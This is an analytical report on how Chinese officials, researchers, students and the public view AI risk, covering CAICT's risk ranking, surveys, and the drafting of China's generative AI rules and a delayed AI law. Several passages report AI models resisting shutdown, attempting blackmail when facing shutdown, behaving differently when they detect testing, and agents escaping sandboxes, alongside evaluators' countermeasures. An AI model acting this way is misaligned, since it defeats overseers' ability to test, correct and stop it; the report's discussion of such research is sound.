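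Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, is more sceptical of the discussion itself. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) observes that experts keep agreeing on shared dangers at conferences while countries compete as hard as before. One explanation Dong gives is that defining AI risk has become its own contest, in which states and companies promote accounts that suit their interests. Dong would rather treat this contest as a way of learning about an uncertain technology than as an obstacle to governance.

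Scientists who fear extinction sometimes put other risks first. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, took part in a meeting of leading AI scientists in London in April 2026. According to the institute's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), their joint statement dealt with AI cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. In it, they warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some of a state's cyberattack methods within a year. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

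### How CAICT ranked loss of control

CAICT has published an explicit ranking of AI risks, which is rare among Chinese official bodies. Its AI safety report, released on 24 November 2025, proposed setting priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because the harm is relatively low but the leaks are likely and the technology is mature. It gave medium to low priority to loss of control from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT judged it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

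Suppose an official scores each risk from one to five for severity, likelihood and maturity, then adds the scores. A chatbot leak might get two, five and five, a total of twelve. Loss of control might get five, one and one, a total of seven. The numbers are invented, but any similar method will push a future danger down the list. Likelihood and maturity both depend largely on how soon the danger could arrive, so the official marks it down twice for being distant.

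The five-point scale also compresses differences in harm. Here the worst disaster imaginable counts as only two and a half times as severe as a data leak. An official who multiplied actual losses by their probabilities could rank the disaster above the leak. A 90% chance of a leak that costs 10 million yuan has an expected cost of 9 million yuan. A one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that costs 10 trillion yuan has an expected cost of 100 million yuan.

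CAICT's ranking is still defensible. A regulator with few specialists can prevent some data leaks this year, whereas nobody has a proven method for controlling AGI, and a probability of one in 100,000 is little more than a guess. CAICT's January report says that the chance that AI will be used in biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. But an official who cannot estimate a probability has no firm basis for calling it small, which weakens the case for a low ranking. And if a country needs five years to train evaluators and pass a law, it has to start well before the danger looks likely.

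The ranking also depends on when it was made. CAICT made it eight months before the Hugging Face incident and reserved high priority for severe, likely risks that already appear in existing systems. If its staff decided that sandbox escapes meet that standard, they could raise the example's likelihood and maturity scores for loss of control to four each. Loss of control would then total thirteen and rank above the data leak under the same method.

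Understanding of the risks within CAICT seems to have been uneven. The November report lists two kinds of frontier risk, "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. Its example of self-awareness is a conversation between AI agents in a non-human language, although programs routinely exchange data in formats people cannot read. The report also omits the risk of AI-assisted nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly called important. CAICT's evaluators focused on a danger they could measure, testing 15 open-source coding models for faulty code and misuse in cyberattacks. They rated two high risk.

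CAICT's regular testing has moved in the same direction. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, notes in his newsletter ChinAI that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. The May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations. We would expect this change if CAICT understood the risks but gave them low priority, although the early tests may also not have worked well.

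### What collections of quotations leave out

People often cite lists of worried statements as evidence that Chinese experts and officials take extreme risks seriously. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements from both countries. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find further search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, senior academics, experts at leading AI companies and people likely to advise policymakers. They focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security.

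Wasil and Durgin found experts in both China and the United States who worried about AGI, AI that rapidly improves itself, and AI that escapes human control. Chinese sources also paid attention to content that breaks the Party's limits on speech, while American ones discussed the role of the US government's AI Safety Institute. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who had raised existential risks as "some influential minority".

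Wasil and Durgin's method can show that some Chinese experts worry about existential risk from AI, but not how common that worry is. Suppose 1,000 Chinese experts have written about AGI and 30 of them fear it could end humanity. A search for "existential risk" that keeps only statements of concern would find plenty to quote. If 600 shared the fear, the published selection might look much the same, since it has room for only a handful of examples. Wasil and Durgin call their approach subjective and say they did not set out to describe the debate over how likely or plausible the risks are.

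Wasil and Durgin also quote fewer officials than their conclusion suggests. They write that "major technical officials and policymakers" in both countries have acknowledged extreme risks. Of their seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, four come from scholars and three from a single TC260 document, the 2024 security requirements for generative AI. Only one of those three concerns an extreme risk. In it, TC260 tells providers to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but leaves providers to decide what caution means. TC260 is more exact in another, where it tells them to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day.

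MIRI's memo of July 2026 is a more partisan collection. Its stated purpose is to show China's desire to coordinate on AI, and every item supports that case. The quotations are useful leads, but they need checking against the originals. MIRI introduces Xi's Shanghai speech by saying he "warned that AI could escape human control", but Xi spoke of measures to forestall loss of control, without saying what would be out of control or how. The memo correctly shows that Xi wants international rules, but it leaves out his praise for open-source AI and his complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. Readers would therefore not learn that he also wants to spread the technology quickly and objects to some of the restrictions other countries have placed on it.

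The memo shows that Chinese diplomats were using this language well before Xi did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was clearly talking about control over machines, but because he was speaking at the UN, his remarks may have been meant for a foreign audience.

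### Diplomacy, Party control or real concern

Critics have two main reasons to discount such statements. The first is that the statements are diplomacy. Xi spoke at an international conference, where he celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization and offered help to developing countries. Lu points out that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns, because doing so supports their claim to global leadership and may help Chinese products abroad. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

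The other reason is that "safety" may refer to the security of the Party. Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that a Chinese company that promises "safe" AI is promising first of all to protect the regime. In December 2024 leading Chinese developers signed a safety pledge, which some Western researchers took as a sign that the two countries' views were converging. Colville's evidence is a generative AI standard released three months later, to which 10 of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed. The standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In sample test questions marketed as a supplement, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

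The best evidence against the diplomatic objection comes from technical documents written for Chinese readers. CAICT's January report, written in Chinese to give companies practical advice, describes an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, tried blackmail in up to 84% of cases. Other research it cites shows that some models behave more safely when they notice they are being tested.

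CAICT then suggests remedies. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use. They can also disguise tests for dangerous chemical and biological abilities as routine tasks, and monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. CAICT borrowed these ideas from foreign companies and researchers, whom it credits, but it matched them to the right problem. Explaining this to Chinese software companies in a long report would have little diplomatic value.

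Other domestic writing supports this. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), a paper by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster and proposes rules for safety thresholds, worst cases and backup systems. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2026) rates model risks as high, medium or low by adapting a method for ranking software flaws. Fang Binxing, a co-author, had warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to protect their own survival. Xi had raised loss of control at the Politburo session in January, before the Shanghai conference.

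This reply is weaker against Colville's objection. Technical reports show what specialists know, but the people who approve chatbots may still care mostly about political content. Chen's article, in a domestic magazine run by the lead AI regulator, supports Colville. The security minister put political security first and, according to published accounts, never mentioned AI that acts on its own. But a party that values control this highly also has reason to fear a system that nobody can control, so the same official might want both a censored chatbot and a reliable off switch. These goals require mostly different measures, though. For example, a company can screen every answer about Taiwan without learning whether its model would disable a shutdown script.

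Public statements can show that an idea has reached a certain office. Wang's remarks make it hard to argue that nobody senior at the CAC has heard of models that escape their sandboxes. Such statements are much weaker evidence that officials believe what they say, especially in a system where they have strong reasons to repeat the leader's phrases. CAICT's January report is more persuasive, partly because it came out six months before Xi's speech and so was not repeating it. Silence is also hard to interpret. An official who never mentions loss of control may be unaware of it, think it unlikely or consider it somebody else's job.

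Xi's speech can affect policy even if he doesn't fully mean what he said. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects it to lead to more pre-release testing of models and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. A CAC drafter who wants a mandatory test for self-replication can now quote Xi in support, but so can a colleague who wants open-weight releases to continue without new restrictions.

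## What surveys and first-hand accounts show about attitudes to AI risk

### A post from inside China

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. On LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, some users hoped this meant Beijing would join a treaty to restrain advanced AI. Lao Mein, an anonymous user in China, thought they were fooling themselves. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023) called the document a public relations statement that nobody in China was discussing. People there were talking about how badly Baidu's chatbot compared with ChatGPT. Lao Mein argued that even if the guidelines became law, they would only regulate data and training, probably because Beijing saw AI as a near-term threat to stability.

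When AI risk came up, Lao Mein's colleagues usually called it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well for work on it, and went back to their tasks.

Another user took hope from this, reasoning that if ordinary technology workers took the problem seriously, the people writing the guidelines presumably understood it and would take reasonable steps. The user asked whether Lao Mein thought they were "well-intentioned" but lacked "the political power to actually enforce useful guidelines". Lao Mein did not reply directly, but wrote elsewhere in the discussion that Chinese experts "simply don't think it's a real issue yet". A month later, in *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), Lao Mein guessed that the government would most likely ignore a well-funded private safety project because officials did not care about the subject. On this view, the main obstacle was lack of interest,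 and lack of power hardly mattered.

Lao Mein's post is decent evidence of how people talked in one workplace but weak evidence about officials, because Lao Mein had worked only at smaller companies and reported no contact with anyone who drafts rules. One reader complained that the post cited almost no evidence. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, described a warmer reception. A Chinese magazine had interviewed this reader about AI safety, and the article drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments.

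Lao Mein was wrong to call the draft mere public relations, since the CAC issued a final version as binding measures that July. Lao Mein's forecast about research has also held up poorly. The post saw no AI safety field in China and expected none within five years without a change of course, and in *Part 2* Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcaster's account of a 2026 visit, lists Chinese papers on self-replication, deception and models that behave differently under evaluation. Most of them closely resemble Western papers, so Lao Mein's complaint that people on Chinese safety forums mainly repeated Western ideas is still partly right, although repeating an experiment on a Chinese model is real research. Concordia AI, the only safety group Lao Mein considered significant in 2023, has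 since joined TC260's working group.

The remark about experts was too sweeping even in 2023. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI in 2021. He also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers. MIRI lists Zeng Yi as another signatory. But the essay calls parts of Huang's paper confused, and suggests that some Chinese experts may discuss safety partly to look like visionaries. Lao Mein had similarly warned that Chinese scientists know which phrases help them publish abroad.

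Other claims have held up better. *Part 2* predicted that Beijing would worry mainly about stability, which fits the security minister's 2026 list of AI risks, where political security comes first. It also argued that the government listens to its own experts, so building up safety research would eventually change official opinion. Xi's use of specialists' vocabulary in July 2026 is consistent with that.

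### AI researchers

Surveys can show how common an attitude is, which anecdotes can't, but few have covered Chinese AI researchers' views on extreme risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers worldwide, collected in June and July 2024. Of the 3,765 who named the country where they worked, about 300 (8%) named China.

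One survey question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Across all countries, the most common answer was malicious use by people, at 10.6%, while 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control and 3.4% concerned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report the Chinese answers separately, and there were too few to support firm conclusions. At the worldwide rate, about ten researchers in China would have named existential risk. The survey was also available only in English, so it probably missed many researchers in China who follow foreign debates less closely.

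The question measures only a person's top worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might still answer "fraud", because fraud is already happening. Answers also varied with expectations about AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of respondents who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

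Many Chinese specialists seem to believe that such AI is possible but distant. In 2023, the Center for Long-term AI (CLAI), a Beijing group run by Zeng, published a survey of students and scholars in AI-related fields. It asked about "strong AI" (强人工智能), which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Corvino and Li (2024) report in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* that 76% thought strong AI was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. Someone with these beliefs can accept that the danger is real without treating it as urgent. CAICT used similar reasoning when it gave loss of control a medium to low priority.

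### Students at two elite universities

Corvino and Li ran their own survey in April 2024, with 1,028 students split almost evenly between Tsinghua and Peking University. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential jobs. The questions followed earlier American polls, especially those by YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities, so the results can be roughly compared. The American polls in the table date from 2023 and covered adults in general.

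| Subject of the question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against; Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for, 6% against | Rethink Priorities: 70% for, 21% against |
| AI's effects on their own daily life | 31% worried, 49% worried little or not at all | Rethink Priorities: 72% worried little or not at all |
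| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 50% thought it likely | Rethink Priorities: 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% worried, 64% not | YouGov: 44% thought extinction very or somewhat likely |

The gap in the last row may partly reflect the wording, because one question asked about worry and the other about likelihood. The questions in the first row are more comparable, and students were much less willing than Americans to pause AI. But fewer students than Americans said they were hardly worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society.

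Two of the students' rankings seem to conflict. When Corvino and Li asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last when asked a nearly identical question. But when the students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy, with 27%.

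A student can consistently believe that AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and that extinction is one of the most worrying things AI could cause. Quoting only one of these rankings could make the students sound complacent or alarmed.

Students at Tsinghua said they were more familiar with AI than those at Peking University did, but they were less likely to think it would surpass human intelligence.

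### The general public

Cross-national polls consistently find great enthusiasm for AI in China. In a 2022 poll by the research company Ipsos, which Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. The Chinese share was the highest of any country polled. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI. However, 79% said that they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets surveyed. Australia had the lowest, at 52%.

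The trend between these years is harder to check because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Chinese data for 2025 that Ipsos supplied but may not have published itself.

CLAI surveyed people in China about "pausing giant AI experiments", which is more relevant to attitudes to catastrophe than excitement about AI products is. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all large-model research. If respondents could choose only one answer, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among the students.

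CLAI also found that 91% thought an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Many respondents therefore wanted binding rules but not a pause. This is a reasonable position, though a framework is easier to support when nobody has said what it would contain or what its drawbacks would be. A better survey question would present a specific trade-off, such as whether a company should delay a popular model for three months while evaluators check whether it can copy itself.

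### How optimism and fear can coexist

Many people who like AI also want strict rules for it. Since 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and 85% wanted government regulation, at least 65% must have held both views. In a Citi survey of 1,800 people in China, most users also had mixed feelings, anxious about jobs but hopeful about earning money with AI.

We can't do the same calculation for extreme risk, because only 17% of the students worried that AI could threaten the human race, and all of them could have been among the 20% who did not call AI beneficial overall. But a student could consistently hold both views. Suppose a student thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will greatly improve life and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. That student could sincerely say that AI will probably do more good than harm, and also want developers to test every new model for signs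 that it might escape.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Chinese drafters who praise innovation at the start of a guideline may therefore be serious about the dangers they list later.

### Translation, samples and political caution

Translation can change what a question means. Corvino and Li found they could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese term for "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). A frontier model need not transform society, so the Chinese term may have sounded less dramatic than the English one.

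The student survey is also harder to interpret because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In the survey, 61% disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". If the Chinese version used *anquan* for "safely", some students may have been thinking about an arms race rather than faulty models.

The samples may also be unrepresentative. Corvino and Li paid students 3 to 20 yuan and recruited them through Treehole, online platforms open only to current students of each university. This kept outsiders away, but students who use a campus forum and answer questions about AI may not be typical even of those two universities. Online polls of the public tend to miss older and rural people, who may also use AI less. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 7.6%, and people with strong feelings about AI may have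 been more likely to reply.

Political caution is harder to measure. The student survey was anonymous, but participants had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Corvino and Li point out that the questions on regulation and cooperation with the United States were political, and that the answers matched the government's preferences. But caution probably does not explain the whole result. Most Americans also favour regulation, and students afraid to criticize the state would be unlikely to make surveillance their top choice, although some may have been thinking of companies that collect their data. Officials would have more reason than students to be careful if a pollster asked whether their own agency's rules worked.

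### What this implies about the drafters

Nobody appears to have published a survey of the people who draft China's AI guidelines. We can make a rough guess from surveys of the groups they come from, such as researchers and graduates of leading universities. In 2024 typical members of these groups were probably optimistic about AI, in favour of regulation and not very worried about extinction. But people who join an AI safety committee are not a random sample of graduates, so the Framework's description of models that deceive evaluators should count for more than this guess. The student and researcher surveys were also done two years before the Hugging Face incident, which could have changed some minds.

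The surveys are more useful as evidence about the pressures on the drafters. Support for regulation is strong, so public hostility probably isn't what keeps the rules weak, although a rule that halted development would be less popular. Of the five explanations for weak rules, this evidence best fits the one in which people understand the risks but give them low priority. Most students did not see AI as a threat to humanity, and Lao Mein's colleagues found the subject interesting but went back to work. They also said they would consider safety jobs if the pay were good, which suggests that funding could change people's priorities faster than persuasion.

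## How drafts are changed before they become rules

In China, a drafter who takes a danger seriously still has to get the rule past others, including companies, rival ministries and the Party leadership, who each have a chance to change or delay it.

### From an idea to a binding rule

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" in which proposals start with an event such as the release of ChatGPT, then pass through Party ideology, public debate and the bureaucracy, often moving back and forth between them. The debate is fairly open by Chinese standards because AI rules are technical and few interest groups have had time to become entrenched. Academics and journalists who documented the working conditions of food delivery riders got worker protections into the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, although the Party wanted that rule mainly to control how news spreads. Companies also use the debate.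 Tencent popularized "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted the term for their 2022 rule.

An issue then needs approval from Party leaders. The CAC takes its concerns to the Party's Central Committee, which in December 2020 issued the first Party document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Rules on both followed within two years. Leaders can stop a proposal at this stage by never taking it up, and outsiders would probably not know they had done so.

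Once it has approval, the CAC writes a draft and publishes it for comment. Anyone may object, but the CAC decides which objections to accept. It then asks other ministries to sign the final text. A ministry that refuses has no formal veto, since the CAC can issue rules alone. But the CAC would lose that ministry's help with enforcement, so it has good reason to accommodate the ministry's objections.

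A law requires more steps. The State Council or another authorized body must submit a bill, and the leaders of the legislature's Standing Committee decide when it goes before the full committee. Xinhua reports that on 4 November 2026 the chairman, Zhao Leji, and his deputies sent forward drafts on water, Antarctica, cross-border corruption and other subjects. A bill they don't send forward can wait for years without being voted down.

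### The generative AI measures, clause by clause

Acting alone, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The comment period ended on 10 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a database entry on the consultation. In July, seven agencies issued the final version, the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The table compares the final Chinese text with Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) English translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

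| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
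| Research and internal use | Ambiguous | Exempt if the provider offers no service to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any service to the public | For services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people |
| Banned content that a model has produced | Filter it, and retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
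| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is grave | No separate fine; other laws may still impose one |
| Issuing agencies | The CAC | The CAC and six others |

The change on training data replaced a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. Suppose a developer collects a billion web pages, 5% of which contain a factual error, and careful filtering brings the share down to 2%. With 20 million faulty pages remaining, the developer would have breached the draft but has probably complied with the final text. The same applies to what a chatbot writes, since nobody in 2023 knew how to build a language model that never states a falsehood. Sheehan, writing before the final text came out, called the draft's standard for data "potentially impossible".

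The exemption for research matters more for catastrophic risk, but it may have changed less than it seems. Huang and colleagues translate the draft as applying to research, development and use, as well as to services for the public. The Chinese sentence could equally mean that the draft applied only to people who develop or use generative AI products in order to serve the public. In that case the CAC only clarified a badly written sentence, rather than giving up control over research. In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, treat the exemption as a real concession to public comments. They write that it greatly reduced the burden on developers who are still building a model, and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI only for their own work.

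The final measures do not cover testing before a model is offered to anyone, which is when it might first escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox during a security test. If a Chinese company ran a similar test on an unreleased model, the measures would not apply, although laws against hacking presumably would.

Even on its broadest reading, the draft had no clause on models that escape, copy themselves or deceive their testers, or on biological and chemical weapons. It required a security assessment only before a public launch. The closest it came to addressing misuse of this kind was an article requiring providers to cut off users who, among other things, write malicious software. The exemption therefore removed no existing safeguard against these risks, though it did remove a basis on which the CAC might later have imposed duties for unreleased models.

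### What the CAC kept

Several clauses became stricter. The April draft had banned subversion, separatism and false information, and in July the agencies also banned content that harms national security or damages the country's image. They required developers to use base models from lawful sources, which the draft had not mentioned, and required the CAC to arrange technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. The draft had a vaguer requirement that providers supply "necessary information", but they must now cooperate with inspections and explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work.

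The CAC gave way mostly on duties that developers could not have met, and kept those closest to its own mission, including the ones on political content and inspections. If it had simply lost a fight with industry, it would probably have lost ground on those too. This suggests that a CAC drafter can get a strict rule adopted when companies are able to comply and the rule serves a purpose the agency cares about. Companies might be able to comply with a rule requiring a test for self-replication, but whether the rule would serve such a purpose depends on how far the agency has come to see escaping models as its problem.

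The removal of the fine is poor evidence that the final rules are weak. A fine of 100,000 yuan would hardly affect a large technology company, and the final text still lets officials suspend its service. The CAC's lawyers may also have removed the fine for legal reasons, since ministries have limited power to create their own fines.

### Who softened the text?

The CAC wrote the draft alone, and six agencies then joined it as signatories, including the NDRC, which is the economic planning body, and the ministries responsible for science and for industry. The CAC usually adds co-signatories at this stage. Three other agencies had signed its rule on recommendation algorithms, and two had signed its rule on deep synthesis, so the longer list doesn't by itself show that anyone overruled the CAC.

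The identities of the new signatories are better evidence. Neither the NDRC nor the science ministry had signed either of the earlier rules. The final text also adds a chapter to the draft promoting shared computing power, public training data and home-grown chips, all of which concern these two agencies. They may have demanded the chapter and softer duties in return for their signatures. Or the CAC may have written the chapter itself and then needed signatures from the agencies whose work it covered.

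The dates are weak evidence of who changed the draft. According to the order that introduces the final text, the CAC approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed, and the ministers signed them on 10 July, nearly seven weeks later. The order does not record how much the text changed between the meeting and the signing. If it hardly changed, the CAC must have made its concessions very quickly, perhaps because officials had already heard the main complaints. If it changed a lot, the other ministries are more likely to have made the changes.

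The change may not have come from a struggle. Officials may have learned from the comments that no one could ensure accurate output. They may also have deliberately published a harsh draft, expecting to retreat. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, put the change in its economic context. After the COVID-19 lockdowns the Party wanted growth, and the final text gave development and security equal weight. These explanations could all be true. The text alone cannot show which of them are, though published minutes or the comments themselves would help.

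### An AI law that keeps being accelerated

The generative AI measures went from draft to final text in three months. The State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its plan in June 2023, but more than three years later, no official draft is public.

Scholars have filled the gap with their own drafts of an AI law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023. DigiChina's English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), labels it unofficial. A second group finished another draft in March 2024. Its Chinese title describes it as scholars' suggestions, but the English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang), carries a note calling it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which foreign readers could easily take to mean a government bill.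 Scholars at Zhejiang University produced another draft in October 2026, according to a Caixin headline.

The 2024 draft covers much more than safety. It would make developers, providers or users liable for misuse in various situations, and would let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, notes that the draft gives special attention to "critical AI" and sets penalties for non-compliance. A separate legal class for critical AI could help with advanced models, because lawmakers could tie duties to the system itself, whether or not a company sells access to it. Zhou Hui, who led the Academy's group, has since gone further, proposing that the State Council be able to suspend particular high-risk technologies.

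These scholars have influence in the policy debate. Sheehan named Zhang Linghan, a leader of the second group, among its notable voices, and people from both groups joined a CAICT specialist in a journal symposium, *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors wrote that most academics now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed sharply about its aims, structure and specific rules. The scholars don't control what happens next, though, because only an official sponsor can turn their articles into a bill.

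Little has happened since. In March 2026 the Standing Committee told the full legislature that it would "enact" laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica that year, and strengthen legislative "research" on AI, etnet reported. By 6 November it had passed all three laws, but no AI law.

In the preface to its plan, published in May, the State Council similarly promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. But the plan's list of 14 draft laws to submit that year, translated in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), does not include one on AI. The list covers finance, road traffic, teachers and customs, among other subjects.

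Officials have nevertheless promised faster work on AI legislation five times in about eight months, counting the State Council's plan. The justice minister, He Rong, said in March that her ministry would accelerate its research on AI legislation. A vice minister, Wu Zeng, said on 27 May that work on comprehensive legislation would speed up, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). On 31 July an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to accelerate the AI law, in a briefing covered by ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November his colleague Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation.

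Caixin reports that Wang spoke of summing up China's experience of governing AI and building the main parts of a system of laws. He also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. This could mean one law with several chapters, or a short general law supplemented by narrower ones. In the second case, rules for frontier models might end up in a later and less prominent document.

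A ministry may well have a confidential draft. If the law appears on the next list of bills for submission, or the legislature publishes a text for comment, that would be much stronger evidence of progress than a sixth promise.

### Why the law might be late

Officials may be delaying a national AI law to protect industry, but some Chinese lawyers defend the delay for other reasons. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a July 2026 article from a Chinese intellectual property firm, argues for rules on particular sectors first and a national law once conditions are right. It argues that power stations and chatbots carry different risks, so a law covering both would be too general to help with either. Meanwhile, lawmakers can learn what works from courts, local rules and pilot schemes. The article also recommends moving the rules on algorithm filing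 and security assessments into higher-ranking legislation when appropriate, to give them more authority.

Sheehan points out that Chinese ministries issued narrow internet rules for more than a decade before the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 tied them together. By that precedent, three years is not a long wait. The argument is weaker for dangers that no narrow rule covers. Officials will learn a lot about chatbots from chatbot filings, but little about what to do when an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory.

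Others worry that fear leads to bad laws. In People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, calls it "unrealistic and potentially stifling" to attempt perfect rules early in a technology's life. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns against letting "risk anxiety" drive legislation. The essay shows awareness of the risks, mentioning the fear that AI could come to dominate people. But it argues that advocates of early, strict and general regulation lump together dangers that belong to different stages of the technology, and treat very different systems as if they were alike. A lawmaker could accept that argument and still pass a narrower law requiring strict tests for the few models capable enough to be dangerous.

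### A platform without powers

Some of the Chinese experts most worried about catastrophe have taken another route, through CnAISDA, the network that Yao and Zeng help lead. It debuted publicly in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study AI safety and a group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Their account draws on interviews with dozens of people and a survey of hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

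China took more than a year to get an AI safety institute. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea. The following month, the Party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but did not specify which risks it meant. Organizations in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become the institute, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

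The solution was a network that could include most of them. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council and has signed international statements on extreme risks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has promoted the network abroad. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development among the members, because it is an industry ministry body with little background in AI. They suggest that its role may be to argue for development.

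In the English version of its founding document, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" for any AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. In the Chinese version, it calls only for early warning about such systems, with no mention of thresholds. The difference may be a translator's choice, but it matters because with a threshold, a developer would know when to stop. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

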